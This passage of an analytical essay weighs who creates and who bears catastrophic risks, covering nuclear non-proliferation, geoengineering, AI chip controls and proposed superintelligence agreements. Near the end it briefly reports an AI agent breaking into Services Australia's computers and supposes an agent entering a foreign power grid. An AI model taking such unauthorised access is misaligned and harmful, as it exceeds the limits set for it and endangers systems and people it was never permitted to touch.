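| | Neither builds | Only this country builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, if the technology is very useful | 0 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| People, if it is less useful | 0 | −1 | −5 | −6 |
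| Leaders, if it is less useful | 0 | 2 | −5 | −3 |

When the technology is very useful, a country's people do better by building it whatever the rival does. They get 2 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't build it, and −3 instead of −5 if it does. If both countries reason this way, both end up with −3, although both would have got 0 if neither had built it. A jury that cared only about its own country would make the same choice as a president.

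When the technology is less useful, the people do better by refusing it whatever the rival does. But if leaders gain 3 extra points from building it, through profits, contracts or prestige, their scores are the same as those in the first row, so they build. Giving ordinary people control would end this race, but the race in the first row would continue until the rivals made an agreement that each could check.

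Two countries would appear to be racing under either explanation, so the race alone doesn't show its cause. History offers some evidence for both. In the late 1950s the US Air Force and its supporters claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when it was behind. The air force and its suppliers stood to gain from the mistake, as Kemp would expect. But the Soviet Union built around 40,000 warheads without private arms companies or billionaires. Its leaders did have secretive and unchecked power, so this case counts against blaming profit more than against Kemp's whole theory.

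Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, doubt that competition makes dangerous technologies inevitable. Carla Zoe Cremer was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at CSER. They point to weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. Governments agreed to ban its hostile use in 1976, and research seems to have declined. They also note that early factory owners chose coal-fired steam engines, although water mills were more reliable and efficient, because engines could run in cities, where many poor people were looking for work. Both cases show that people choose which technologies to develop. However, weather weapons were not very effective, so governments lost little by giving them up. The Soviet Union joined a ban on biological weapons in the 1970s but secretly expanded its programme, which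 shows that a ban may fail if nobody can verify compliance.

### Whose future would be lost?

Cremer and Kemp's main target is the set of values behind the field's most influential books, which they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines three beliefs:

- Transhumanism sees value in using technology to move beyond present human bodies and minds, for example by living for centuries or as a digital simulation.
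- Total utilitarianism aims for the largest possible sum of well-being, and so treats creating many happy people as a gain.
- Strong longtermism holds that, at least in some situations, the best choice is the one with the best effects on the very distant future.

Bostrom defined an existential catastrophe partly as a failure to reach "technological maturity", meaning the highest feasible levels of economic production and control over nature. On this definition, nuclear war could be an existential catastrophe, and so could a billion years in which people lived fairly and sustainably without much new technology. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Kemp adds that a successful effort to limit economic growth could also count as an existential catastrophe, even if growth would otherwise have destroyed civilisation.

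Few people would accept that comparison, but Cremer and Kemp have only indirect evidence of how many share the underlying beliefs. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. In another, from 2007, about 90 per cent of 760 members of a transhumanist association were men, with a median age in the early thirties. The second survey covers only people who joined the association, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many other people would like to live to 200.

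These values could make researchers less interested in who creates a risk, because someone who cares only about total welfare can ignore who gains and who is exposed. Bostrom wrote that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives directly. By that measure, a flood that ruins a million Bangladeshis hardly matters. But these values don't determine whom researchers blame. A utilitarian who thought ExxonMobil was the greatest threat to the distant future would have a strong reason to oppose it.

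Ord answers the charge of narrowness by leaving the ideal future open. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's long-term potential, and proposes that people first make the world safe and then spend a long time discussing what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that one can't protect a potential without some idea of what it includes. People can disagree about whether a ban on advanced AI would make humanity safe or deprive it of a great future, so the disagreement about its potential starts long before Ord's proposed discussion would begin.

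Cremer and Kemp do accept that people with very different values can agree that extinction is bad. This potential for agreement is the field's best defence. Ord writes that protecting the future is "not owned by the rich or the poor", and a working asteroid defence would save a bricklayer in Delhi as surely as a banker in London. Cremer and Kemp therefore suggest studying extinction separately from the question of which future would be best, so that people who reject transhumanism could use the results. The proposal is sensible, but it won't remove every conflict, because most of the burden of a measure that protects everybody from extinction may still fall on people who had no part in choosing it.

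### Who pays for the research?

Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished their paper with a new summary, in which they say that the approach is aligned with the interests of elites who contribute to existential risk. The original paper gives figures for the field's funding. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI and nuclear weapons, began with $10 million from Elon Musk. Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune in technology, co-founded CSER. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had given more than $37 million to work on global catastrophic risks, $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $196 million to work on AI risks. These grants total about $332 million, though some of the AI money went to work on dangers that were not existential.

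Some of these donors also have a stake in the technology. Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI. This is a clear conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove that anyone changed a conclusion. Donors may instead choose researchers who already agree with them, which could narrow the range of views in the field without any pressure on individuals.

Cremer and Kemp saw a sign of bias in the field's advice. Ord recommended research into safe advanced AI instead of halting or delaying its development, while others in the field were willing to stop dangerous experiments on viruses. Cremer and Kemp suspected that researchers treated the two differently because AI is central to the techno-utopian future they wanted and virus experiments are not. Another possible reason is that AI has far more commercial uses, which makes a ban harder to achieve.

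The charge fits the field less well now. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2025 petition to ban superintelligence, a product that several of the field's donors had invested in. Cremer and Kemp also published their critical paper while working at institutes that such donors supported. But in a December 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people in the field, Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop the paper's publication because they feared losing grants. This is one side's account, but it describes how money could influence research without any donor asking for anything.

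*The People's History of Collapse*, a later post on the same forum, welcomes *Goliath's Curse* and agrees with Kemp that inequality makes societies fragile and democratic participation makes them more resilient. Criticism of elites is therefore not taboo on the forum. Finding out whether money affects conclusions would require comparing what researchers with and without these grants recommend on the same question, such as whether to halt frontier AI.

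### Why climate-justice philosophers avoid the term

Existential-risk researchers may say too little about justice, but philosophers of justice have also said little about existential risk. In *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, McLaughlin (2024) asks why they have said so little when climate protesters constantly talk about extinction.

One possible reason is that climate change can't kill everyone. Ord finds it "difficult to see" how even 13°C of warming could do so directly, and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, thinks that rich countries could adapt to 7 to 10°C. McLaughlin distrusts this confidence, without claiming that extinction is likely. Few scientists have studied such extreme warming, and the greater danger may be indirect, if heat and hunger lead to wars or epidemics that a weakened society can't handle.

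The two groups also differ in tone. MacAskill acknowledges that warming will hit hardest those who contributed least, yet he writes of "great progress on climate change". The philosopher Henry Shue calls the same political record "shamefully and pathetically unambitious". Ord warns that making existential risk a partisan issue would be a disaster, while writers on climate justice spend much of their time deciding who is to blame. Ord avoids blame on purpose, which supports Natalie Jones's complaint better than any single sentence about small contributions does. He has a practical reason, since a cause that offends half the voters may fail. But people who have lost a harvest to someone else's emissions can hardly make their case without saying who is responsible.

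McLaughlin's own explanation is that theories of climate justice set limits far stricter than human survival requires. Darrel Moellendorf, for example, argues that warming must not prolong global poverty, which in his view rules out anything above 1.5°C. Philosophers then work out how countries should share the cost of staying within the limit, assuming that every country will do its part. Staying within such a strict limit would also prevent extinction, so the theories don't need to address it separately. But governments have not done their part, so McLaughlin considers three ways to bring extinction back into the theory.

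The philosopher Johann Frick thinks humanity has a value of its own, based on abilities such as language, reason and the appreciation of art and science, and that each generation has some reason to preserve it. On this view, people who risk causing human extinction would commit an additional wrong. McLaughlin doubts that this adds much to the wrong of causing immense suffering, and worries that a list favouring rational thought and science reflects one culture's idea of what matters. Many Indigenous peoples have already lived through the destruction of their societies, and a theory about "humanity" as a whole can make it easy to overlook who destroyed them.

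Samuel Scheffler argues that the harm of extinction falls on people alive now. He imagines that everyone becomes infertile, so that humanity will die out peacefully, and argues that many of our projects would lose their point. Climate change might threaten meaning in a similar way. Surveys find young people who believe humanity is doomed, but most respond with fear and anger rather than the apathy Scheffler predicts. They also fear for their own safety, which he deliberately leaves out of his example.

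The third way, which McLaughlin finds most promising, is that the possibility of catastrophe might justify protest that would otherwise be wrong. Andreas Malm, a Swedish writer, defends sabotaging fossil-fuel equipment and letting down the tyres of large cars, provided nobody gets hurt. Opponents answer that militant acts may drive away the mass support a movement needs, and that people can excuse almost anything by calling the situation an emergency. McLaughlin takes no side on particular tactics and points out that serious injustice might justify some of them even without a risk of extinction.

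This third way joins the two subjects because each supplies what the other lacks. The size of the danger may help to justify an unusual act, but a protester also needs an account of who is responsible to decide whose tyres to let down. Governments can argue from emergency too, and they have police and armies to act on that argument.

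## Do programmes to reduce catastrophic risk protect the position of those who created it?

Suppose the company with the chlorine tanks persuades the town council to ban anyone else from storing chlorine in the town. The ban makes residents safer than they would be beside two such plants, but it also lets the company keep its tanks and protects it from local competition. Many international programmes to reduce catastrophic risk resemble this ban, because the states and companies that created a danger are often the only ones able to do much about it.

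Four questions help to show whom a programme serves:

1. Does it lower the danger to the people exposed?
2. Does it bind those who created the danger?
3. Does it give the exposed a say?
4. Does it share the benefits of the technology?

The chlorine ban lowers the danger, but it doesn't bind the company or make it share its profits. Residents have a say only if they can vote the council out.

### A treaty with two classes of state

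The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA), which came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China are the five countries that qualify. China first tested a bomb little more than two years before the cutoff. India exploded its first device in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear state and would have to give up its weapons.

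Non-nuclear states promise never to make or receive nuclear weapons, and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material. The five nuclear states promise not to hand over their weapons or help anyone else make them, but the treaty doesn't require them to admit inspectors.

In exchange, non-nuclear states keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and countries with the technology agree to share it. All parties also promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The promise has no deadline, and a government could negotiate for decades without dismantling any warheads.

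The drafters even tried to share the benefits of nuclear explosions, which some engineers then hoped to use to dig canals and harbours. Non-nuclear states were to get this service cheaply, with no charge for research. Nobody uses nuclear explosions this way today, so the shared benefits are mainly power stations, medical isotopes and training.

An amendment needs a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states, so each of the five can veto any change to the definition, which favours them. The international relations scholar Hedley Bull observed at the time that arms agreements were reducing the chance of nuclear war in a way that also served the superpowers' interest in keeping the existing distribution of power.

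Even so, the two superpowers did not simply impose the treaty. The UN General Assembly endorsed it by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). Most of the governments that voted yes were giving up a weapon they might one day have wanted. The IAEA's record lists Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia as the four opponents. India, Brazil and Argentina abstained, as did France, which already had the bomb.

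### "Nuclear apartheid"

India tested five more nuclear devices in May 1998. A few months later, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998). He objected above all to a 1995 decision by the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, who extended it indefinitely and without conditions when its original 25-year term ended. Singh thought this made five countries' arsenals legitimate for ever.

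Singh added that most of the world already enjoyed nuclear protection. North America, Europe and Russia belonged to a security system that included four nuclear powers, Japan and South Korea relied on the United States, and China had its own bomb. Africa and southern Asia lacked this protection. India also had two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan, and China had helped Pakistan build its weapons. If deterrence works in the West, he asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?"

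People who believe that nuclear weapons keep the peace in Europe have no good answer to that question. The treaty's own definition creates the inequality, and a date in 1967 is a poor reason for letting Britain have weapons that India may not. But Singh's remedy gave India equal standing without making the people around it safer. Pakistan tested its own devices before the month was over, though, as Singh says, it had probably had the capability for years. An article in the South Asian magazine Himal rejected the argument at the time, pointing out that India's relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had been improving and that India had long described nuclear deterrence as "abhorrent".

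Equality between states is also different from equality between people. A farmer in Bihar has hardly more influence over a nuclear war than one in Kenya, and he lives much closer to the likely targets. The word "apartheid" is also awkward because of South Africa's own history. Its apartheid government secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Nelson Mandela's government later helped negotiate the indefinite extension that Singh condemned.

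### What non-nuclear states get from it

In 1963 President Kennedy said that by the 1970s there might be 15, 20 or 25 countries with nuclear weapons. Today there are nine. That makes 36 pairs of countries that could fight a nuclear war, whereas 25 countries would make 300. The danger would not have grown eightfold, because most of these pairs, such as Britain and France, have no quarrel. But every new arsenal adds some chance of a war, a theft or a false alarm, and the famine after a large enough war would reach countries that had no part in it. People in countries without nuclear weapons, such as Kenya, are therefore somewhat safer each time another country decides against building them.

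It is less clear how much of this restraint the treaty caused. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty, and that no country has succeeded in making nuclear weapons while under it and its inspections. One explanation is that inspections reassure rivals. If Brazil can see that Argentina has no bomb programme, it has less reason to start one.

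On the other hand, countries that never wanted nuclear weapons had the least reason to refuse to sign the treaty, so comparing members with non-members tends to overstate its effect. Thirteen statistical studies reached different results, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. American promises to defend Germany, Japan and South Korea may have done as much as the treaty did to keep those countries from building a bomb. The NPT probably still helped, since a government that wants to cheat has to hide its work from inspectors and risk sanctions if they find it.

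The nuclear powers can claim to have done some disarming too. The world had around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, nearly six times as many as now. The reduction was due mostly to the end of the Cold War and to agreements between Moscow and Washington, the last of which has now expired.

### The 2026 review conference

The parties meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working. The meeting of April and May 2026 in New York was the third in a row to end without an agreed text. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) describes four weeks of argument between the United States and Iran, whose nuclear sites American and Israeli forces had bombed. The Americans wanted the text to state that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. According to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026),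 Iran refused and objected that the conference had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks.

Both sides had a real complaint. Iran had enriched uranium almost to weapons grade and kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. But Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state, and the countries that bombed its inspected facilities had nuclear weapons themselves. One of them, Israel, has never joined the treaty.

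In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026), Mark Goodman blames the conference's failure on a single regional dispute, the one over Iran. He thinks these conferences should stop concentrating on such disputes, though they can't ignore them. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) agrees that Iran was the main cause but argues that the meeting might have failed anyway for another reason. The text that delegates failed to adopt is in some ways more revealing than the deadlock, because the five nuclear-weapon states had already weakened it.

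The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first draft with the last. Negotiators dropped references to the urgency of disarmament, calls for a successor to New START and for a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, and a passage on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. They also dropped the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely, which was the point that worried Singh. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific commitments, although they disagreed about almost everything else.

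Non-nuclear states won one argument. The United States tried to delete the draft's support for the treaty banning nuclear tests, but a large majority kept it in. The final draft would also have set aside time at the next conference, in 2031, to question the five nuclear-weapon states about reports on their own arsenals. That modest form of accountability was lost because the draft was not adopted.

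These conferences work by consensus, so Fiji can block a text as easily as Russia can. But a country that wants disarmament gains little from this veto, because blocking a text does not remove any warheads. The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026) notes that earlier conferences agreed on disarmament plans, with 13 steps in 2000 and 64 actions in 2010. The five nuclear-weapon states have left much of both plans undone. Many non-nuclear states have since joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has signed.

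### Watching everyone

The NPT works partly because bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and fairly easy for inspectors to trace. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Millions of people would then have the means to cause an explosion, and a few of them would do it.

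Bostrom hypothesises that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, police can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and no authority can make states cooperate when each gains by refusing. People's motives also vary so widely that someone will always want to cause destruction.

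Bostrom considers two remedies. Much stronger preventive policing would stop individuals from causing a catastrophe, and effective global governance would stop states from racing or striking first. He illustrates the policing with a world where everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Computers screen the recordings, and human officers look at anything suspicious. He does not recommend building this now. He argues that the case for building it gets stronger the more likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true, and he acknowledges that it could lead to tyranny.

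If plotters are rare, even an accurate detection system could mostly flag innocent people. Suppose one person in ten million is planning mass murder, or 800 of the world's eight billion people. A system that detects 99 per cent of them finds 792. If it wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it also flags eight million innocent people, about 10,000 for every real plotter. Officers would have to check everyone flagged, and in a country that already spies on journalists, they would have a new reason to open a journalist's file.

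Bostrom's proposal would bind the creators if governments adopted all of it, because global governance has to restrain powerful states as well as lone attackers. But policing is easier to introduce than global governance. A strong government can soon start watching its own citizens on its own, and can sell the equipment abroad. Restraining that government would require its rivals to agree and its own leaders to give up power. The likely result is a lot of policing and very little governance, which would leave the states with the largest weapons programmes free to continue them.

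### Cooling countries that don't control the thermostat

Solar geoengineering may be a cheap way to reduce heat, which most people exposed to climate change would welcome. In the most studied form, aircraft would spray sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms tiny droplets that reflect some sunlight back into space. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had the same effect and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so. A modest programme would cost an estimated few billion dollars a year, far less than replacing the world's coal plants. But the carbon dioxide would stay in the air and keep making the oceans more acidic.

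Hot countries suffer most from extra heat, so they might gain most from solar geoengineering. *Climate econometric models indicate solar geoengineering would reduce inter-country income inequality* (Harding, Ricke and colleagues, 2020) tested several models of how temperature affects economic growth. Their estimates of the total gain differed, but in all of them geoengineering reduced income differences between countries. *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality* (Harding, Vecchi and colleagues, 2024) found that it would reduce deaths in hotter, poorer regions and somewhat increase them in cooler, richer ones, where cold kills more people. In this respect, geoengineering would partly reverse the harm that the large emitters have done.

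Both studies assume a well-designed and steady programme, but governments might spray where it suits them. In climate models, particles released only in the northern hemisphere push tropical rains southwards and could bring drought to the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara.

Stopping suddenly would also be dangerous. The world is warming by roughly a quarter of a degree per decade, so one degree takes about forty years. If a programme had been offsetting one degree of warming and then stopped, most of that warming could arrive within about a decade, leaving farmers far less time to adjust. Whoever ran the aircraft could therefore dominate everyone who had come to depend on the cooling.

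Opinion in the Global South on solar geoengineering is divided. In 2018 a group of scholars from developing countries, including Atiq Rahman of Bangladesh and Paulo Artaxo of Brazil, argued in *Nature* that developing countries should lead the research because they have the most to gain or lose. They wanted knowledge and a say in decisions, but did not recommend using the technology. In 2023 African environment ministers called for a global mechanism to prevent its use. The Nigerian climate scholar Chukwumerije Okereke fears that geoengineering will give rich countries an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels, and objects to using Africa as a laboratory. Mexico announced a ban in January 2023 after an American start-up released balloons carrying sulphur there without seeking permission.

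Ordinary people seem more open to it than those ministers are. Baum, Fritz and colleagues (2024) surveyed over 30,000 people in 30 countries for *Public perceptions and support of climate intervention technologies across the Global North and Global South*. People in the Global South supported these technologies more, but they also worried more that the risks of solar geoengineering would fall unequally on poor countries. These views are consistent, because a bricklayer in Delhi might want cooler summers without wanting Washington or a private company to control the temperature.

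A ban on geoengineering would not be neutral either, since it would leave the bricklayer in the heat. Its supporters have to show that large emitters would cut emissions faster without the option of geoengineering, and the emitters' record since 1990 gives little reason to expect that. Supporters of geoengineering have to show that emitters would still make cuts with that option available, since the spraying would not oblige any oil company to produce less oil.

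### Rationing the chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly to slow Chinese military and surveillance technology. Some people who worry about an AI catastrophe support the controls because a developer is more likely to stop and test a dangerous model if no rival is close behind.

This reasoning depends on how the leader uses the extra time. If American companies have a six-month lead and spend it on safety tests, people elsewhere may benefit. If they use it to train the next model, the controls only determine whose dangerous model comes first. American law does not require companies to be careful in exchange for their lead, so the controls restrict China's developers but not American ones.

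Other countries briefly faced the prospect of limits too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy leading chips freely, and China, Russia and some others could buy almost none. More than 100 countries in between, including India and Brazil, would have faced caps, with a basic national allowance equal to about 50,000 of these chips over roughly two years. xAI already had 100,000 in a single data centre. The rule was partly meant to stop smuggling, but the countries in the middle group had no vote on it, and it would have made their dependence on American computing services harder to end.

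The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a fairly powerful chip, to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026) reports that the company's August 2026 forecast still included no data-centre revenue from China. People who hoped the controls would protect them from dangerous AI had no part in these decisions. The controls are also unreliable as a safety measure, because Washington can exchange them for a share of sales.

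### A ban led by two powers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes treating the two leading countries much more strictly. The paper, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, would limit the total number of calculations used to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal everywhere, training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller projects could go ahead freely.

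Inspectors would enforce this by tracking the chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. At half their peak speed, 16 such chips perform roughly 8 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second. They would need about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one, so a hidden cluster of that size would be of little use for building superintelligence. The plan also restricts research into better training methods, because these could produce a dangerous model with fewer calculations.

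Unlike the NPT, this proposal sets one rule for everybody. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and one of OpenAI's free models each took four or five times as many calculations as the upper limit allows. The researchers admit that the United States would give up its lead.

The agreement would be unequal because the United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs it. They could add others with great power or special influence over AI development. Countries that joined the agreement could receive security benefits and access to AI computing for permitted uses. Those that refused could face sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition could disrupt a project it considered dangerous. Brazil and Nigeria would therefore have less formal influence than they have at an NPT conference, where their delegates can block a text.

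The researchers favour a small council because fewer members can change the rules faster, which matters if a new training method suddenly makes the old limits useless. They also think only the United States and China could make the ban work. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries made a pact but didn't enforce it worldwide, the next developer would undermine it within perhaps a couple of years.

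Existing models raise a problem similar to the NPT's 1967 cutoff date. The plan lets people keep using current AI but forbids new training on the same scale. Developers that trained their models before the deadline could keep selling them, while a Nigerian developer could never train an equal one. The ban would protect the leaders' products from new competitors, though it would also end their hopes of building something better. Requiring the leaders to license their existing models cheaply to everyone would reduce this advantage.

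For someone with no chips, the case for joining depends mainly on how likely the catastrophe is. If the chance of extinction were 10 per cent, being outside the council would matter little by comparison. If it were one in a billion, the agreement would mainly restrict who may develop a useful technology. The researchers concede that the political will for such a ban did not exist when they wrote in 2025.

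### Promises to slow down

Some of that willingness appeared a year later, partly from the laboratories. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, and Elon Musk posted his agreement, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

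Employees had spoken up too. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that month, warning that AI could kill everyone. In early October, people who had recently left the laboratories gave evidence to New York's city council about the risks.

Sceptics suspect that the leading companies want rules that keep newcomers out, while supporters reply that the people who build these systems know the danger best. The form of a slowdown is better evidence than guesses about Amodei's motives, which can't settle the question. A limit on the most powerful training hurts the leaders most, because they must stop while competitors catch up, whereas an expensive licence for every developer hurts small companies most. Outside evaluation falls somewhere between the two, and its effect depends largely on whether the evaluators can publish their findings and who can dismiss them.

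The Trump administration chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026 the president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. A few days later Trump named Jay Clayton to head what he called a "Super Intelligence Force".

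Good auditors could catch a fault that a hurried company had missed, and the accord may make such audits normal. But the companies can leave the accord without breaking any law. If another OpenAI agent broke into Services Australia's computers, Australians would have no rights to enforce under the accord, which their government did not sign.

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States also announced on 25 September a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments don't yet use the same name for the dialogue.

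An incident channel could greatly benefit people in both countries and elsewhere. If an experimental American agent got into the control system of a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for an attack and retaliate unless it quickly received an explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a similar line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their leaders could exchange messages. But Australia, where an agent did break in, is not included in this channel. The United Nations' AI bodies have far wider membership, but they can't bind a company or a government.

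### Unequal programmes that still protect

| Programme | Lowers the danger? | Binds the creators? | Gives the exposed a say? | Shares the benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Probably, by limiting the spread | Weakly: they must negotiate on disarmament, with no deadline | They can block texts but not weapons | Civil nuclear technology, yes |
| Bostrom's policing and global governance | Only if mass destruction becomes easy, and at the risk of tyranny | Global governance would; policing alone would not | Bostrom leaves this open | Safety, but nothing more |
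| Solar geoengineering | Probably, for hot countries, if it is steady and well placed | No | Not at present | Hot countries might gain most |
| US chip export controls | Uncertain | Chinese developers, but not American ones | No | No; they restrict access |
| Proposed superintelligence agreement | Yes, if the danger is real and inspection works | Yes | Very little at first | Some computing for countries that join |
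| Company pledges and the White House accord | Possibly | Only by promise | No | No |
| US–China AI dialogue | Possibly, by preventing misunderstandings | No | No | No |

An unequal programme protects people best when most of the danger it removes would have come from newcomers. Suppose the existing nuclear powers create a 0.5 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, and another sixteen nuclear-armed states would add 1 percentage point. Over 50 years, the risk would be about 53 per cent with the newcomers (1 − 0.985⁵⁰) and about 22 per cent without them. A treaty that kept the newcomers out would be unfair but still very good for a bystander. It would not reduce the remaining 22 per cent, all of which would come from the countries that kept their weapons.

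This reasoning gives less support to chip controls. If advanced AI could kill everyone, the danger comes first from the companies that already lead, so holding back those behind them removes only part of it. Solar geoengineering is different because a poor country could gain from cooling that it did not control. The country would remain safer only while somebody kept the aircraft flying, so its government has good reason to demand a share in running them before spraying begins.

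Other countries should ask for such a share while the creators still need their agreement. When the NPT's members extended it indefinitely in 1995, its non-nuclear states gave up their best chance to make each renewal depend on disarmament. Nigeria could sensibly accept a superintelligence ban run by Washington and Beijing for its first ten years, but refuse to sign unless the text gave other countries seats on the council after that.

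## What have the exposed countries obtained by treaty, in court and at the United Nations?

The states and companies that create catastrophic risks rarely need the signatures of exposed countries. Nigeria, for example, can refuse to sign a superintelligence agreement only if it is offered one. Over the past thirty years, exposed countries have therefore tried measures that don't require the creators' permission. They can write a treaty among themselves, ask an international court for its opinion, or outvote the great powers in the UN General Assembly.

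### A ban written without the nuclear powers

In July 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. All the nuclear-armed states and nearly all of their allies had stayed away from the negotiations. The treaty came into force in January 2021.

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) forbids parties to develop, test, make, own, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They also may not host another country's nuclear weapons or help anyone do what the treaty forbids. The treaty goes further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has not stopped Germany from hosting American bombs. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW*, a country that joins also gives up extended deterrence, the protection of an ally's nuclear weapons.

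A nuclear-armed state could also join the treaty, but it would have to take its weapons out of service immediately and destroy them under an agreed plan. *A ban on nuclear weapons*, by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), gives a limit of ten years for destroying them. ICAN won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the treaty. Two-thirds of the parties can adopt an amendment, and no group of states has a veto.

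But the rules bind only the parties, and none of them has nuclear weapons. Britain refused to sign in its *UK statement on treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons*, issued the day after the vote. It also rejected any argument that the treaty could bind outsiders by creating customary law, the rules that states generally follow and regard as law. Britain is probably right, since a custom can hardly form while every state with the weapons openly objects.

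The treaty also puts some of the duty to help victims on the countries that suffered the tests. Each party must care for people on its territory harmed by nuclear explosions and try to clean up contaminated land. Kiribati, a Pacific state of about 130,000 people, must therefore provide medical care to anyone there injured by British and American tests around 1960. A party that carried out tests has a responsibility to help, but Britain and the United States are not parties. The drafters could not impose duties on states that refused to join, but they preserved any claim Kiribati may have against those states under other law.

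### The first review conference

The parties met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 to review the treaty. It had 75 parties by then, and another 26 countries had signed but not ratified it. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026) reports that 46 countries came as observers and that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

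The main practical result was a UN-managed scheme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with governments and organisations that offer help. States have carried out more than 2,000 such tests since 1945. Under the scheme, an island community with contaminated soil might find a government willing to pay for a survey, but no government or organisation is required to offer help.

A trust fund would have given victims a more reliable source of money. In January, *Challenging hierarchies in the nuclear order* (Wunderlich, 2026) reported that the parties hoped to establish one at this conference. In June, *Steps Towards a Voluntary Trust Fund for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Khotcholava, 2026) examined ways to set it up. The parties postponed the fund, which left long-term finance unresolved, according to *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*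 (Arete News, 2026). Most of the fund's money would probably still have come from countries that never tested a bomb.

The parties also adopted a declaration that rejects the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control as AI enters command systems. Months earlier, negotiators had dropped a passage on human control from the Non-Proliferation Treaty's draft text. Because no nuclear-armed state took part in the ban treaty's conference, the parties could agree on such language easily, but it commits none of those states to anything.

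### Can the treaty shame states that never signed it?

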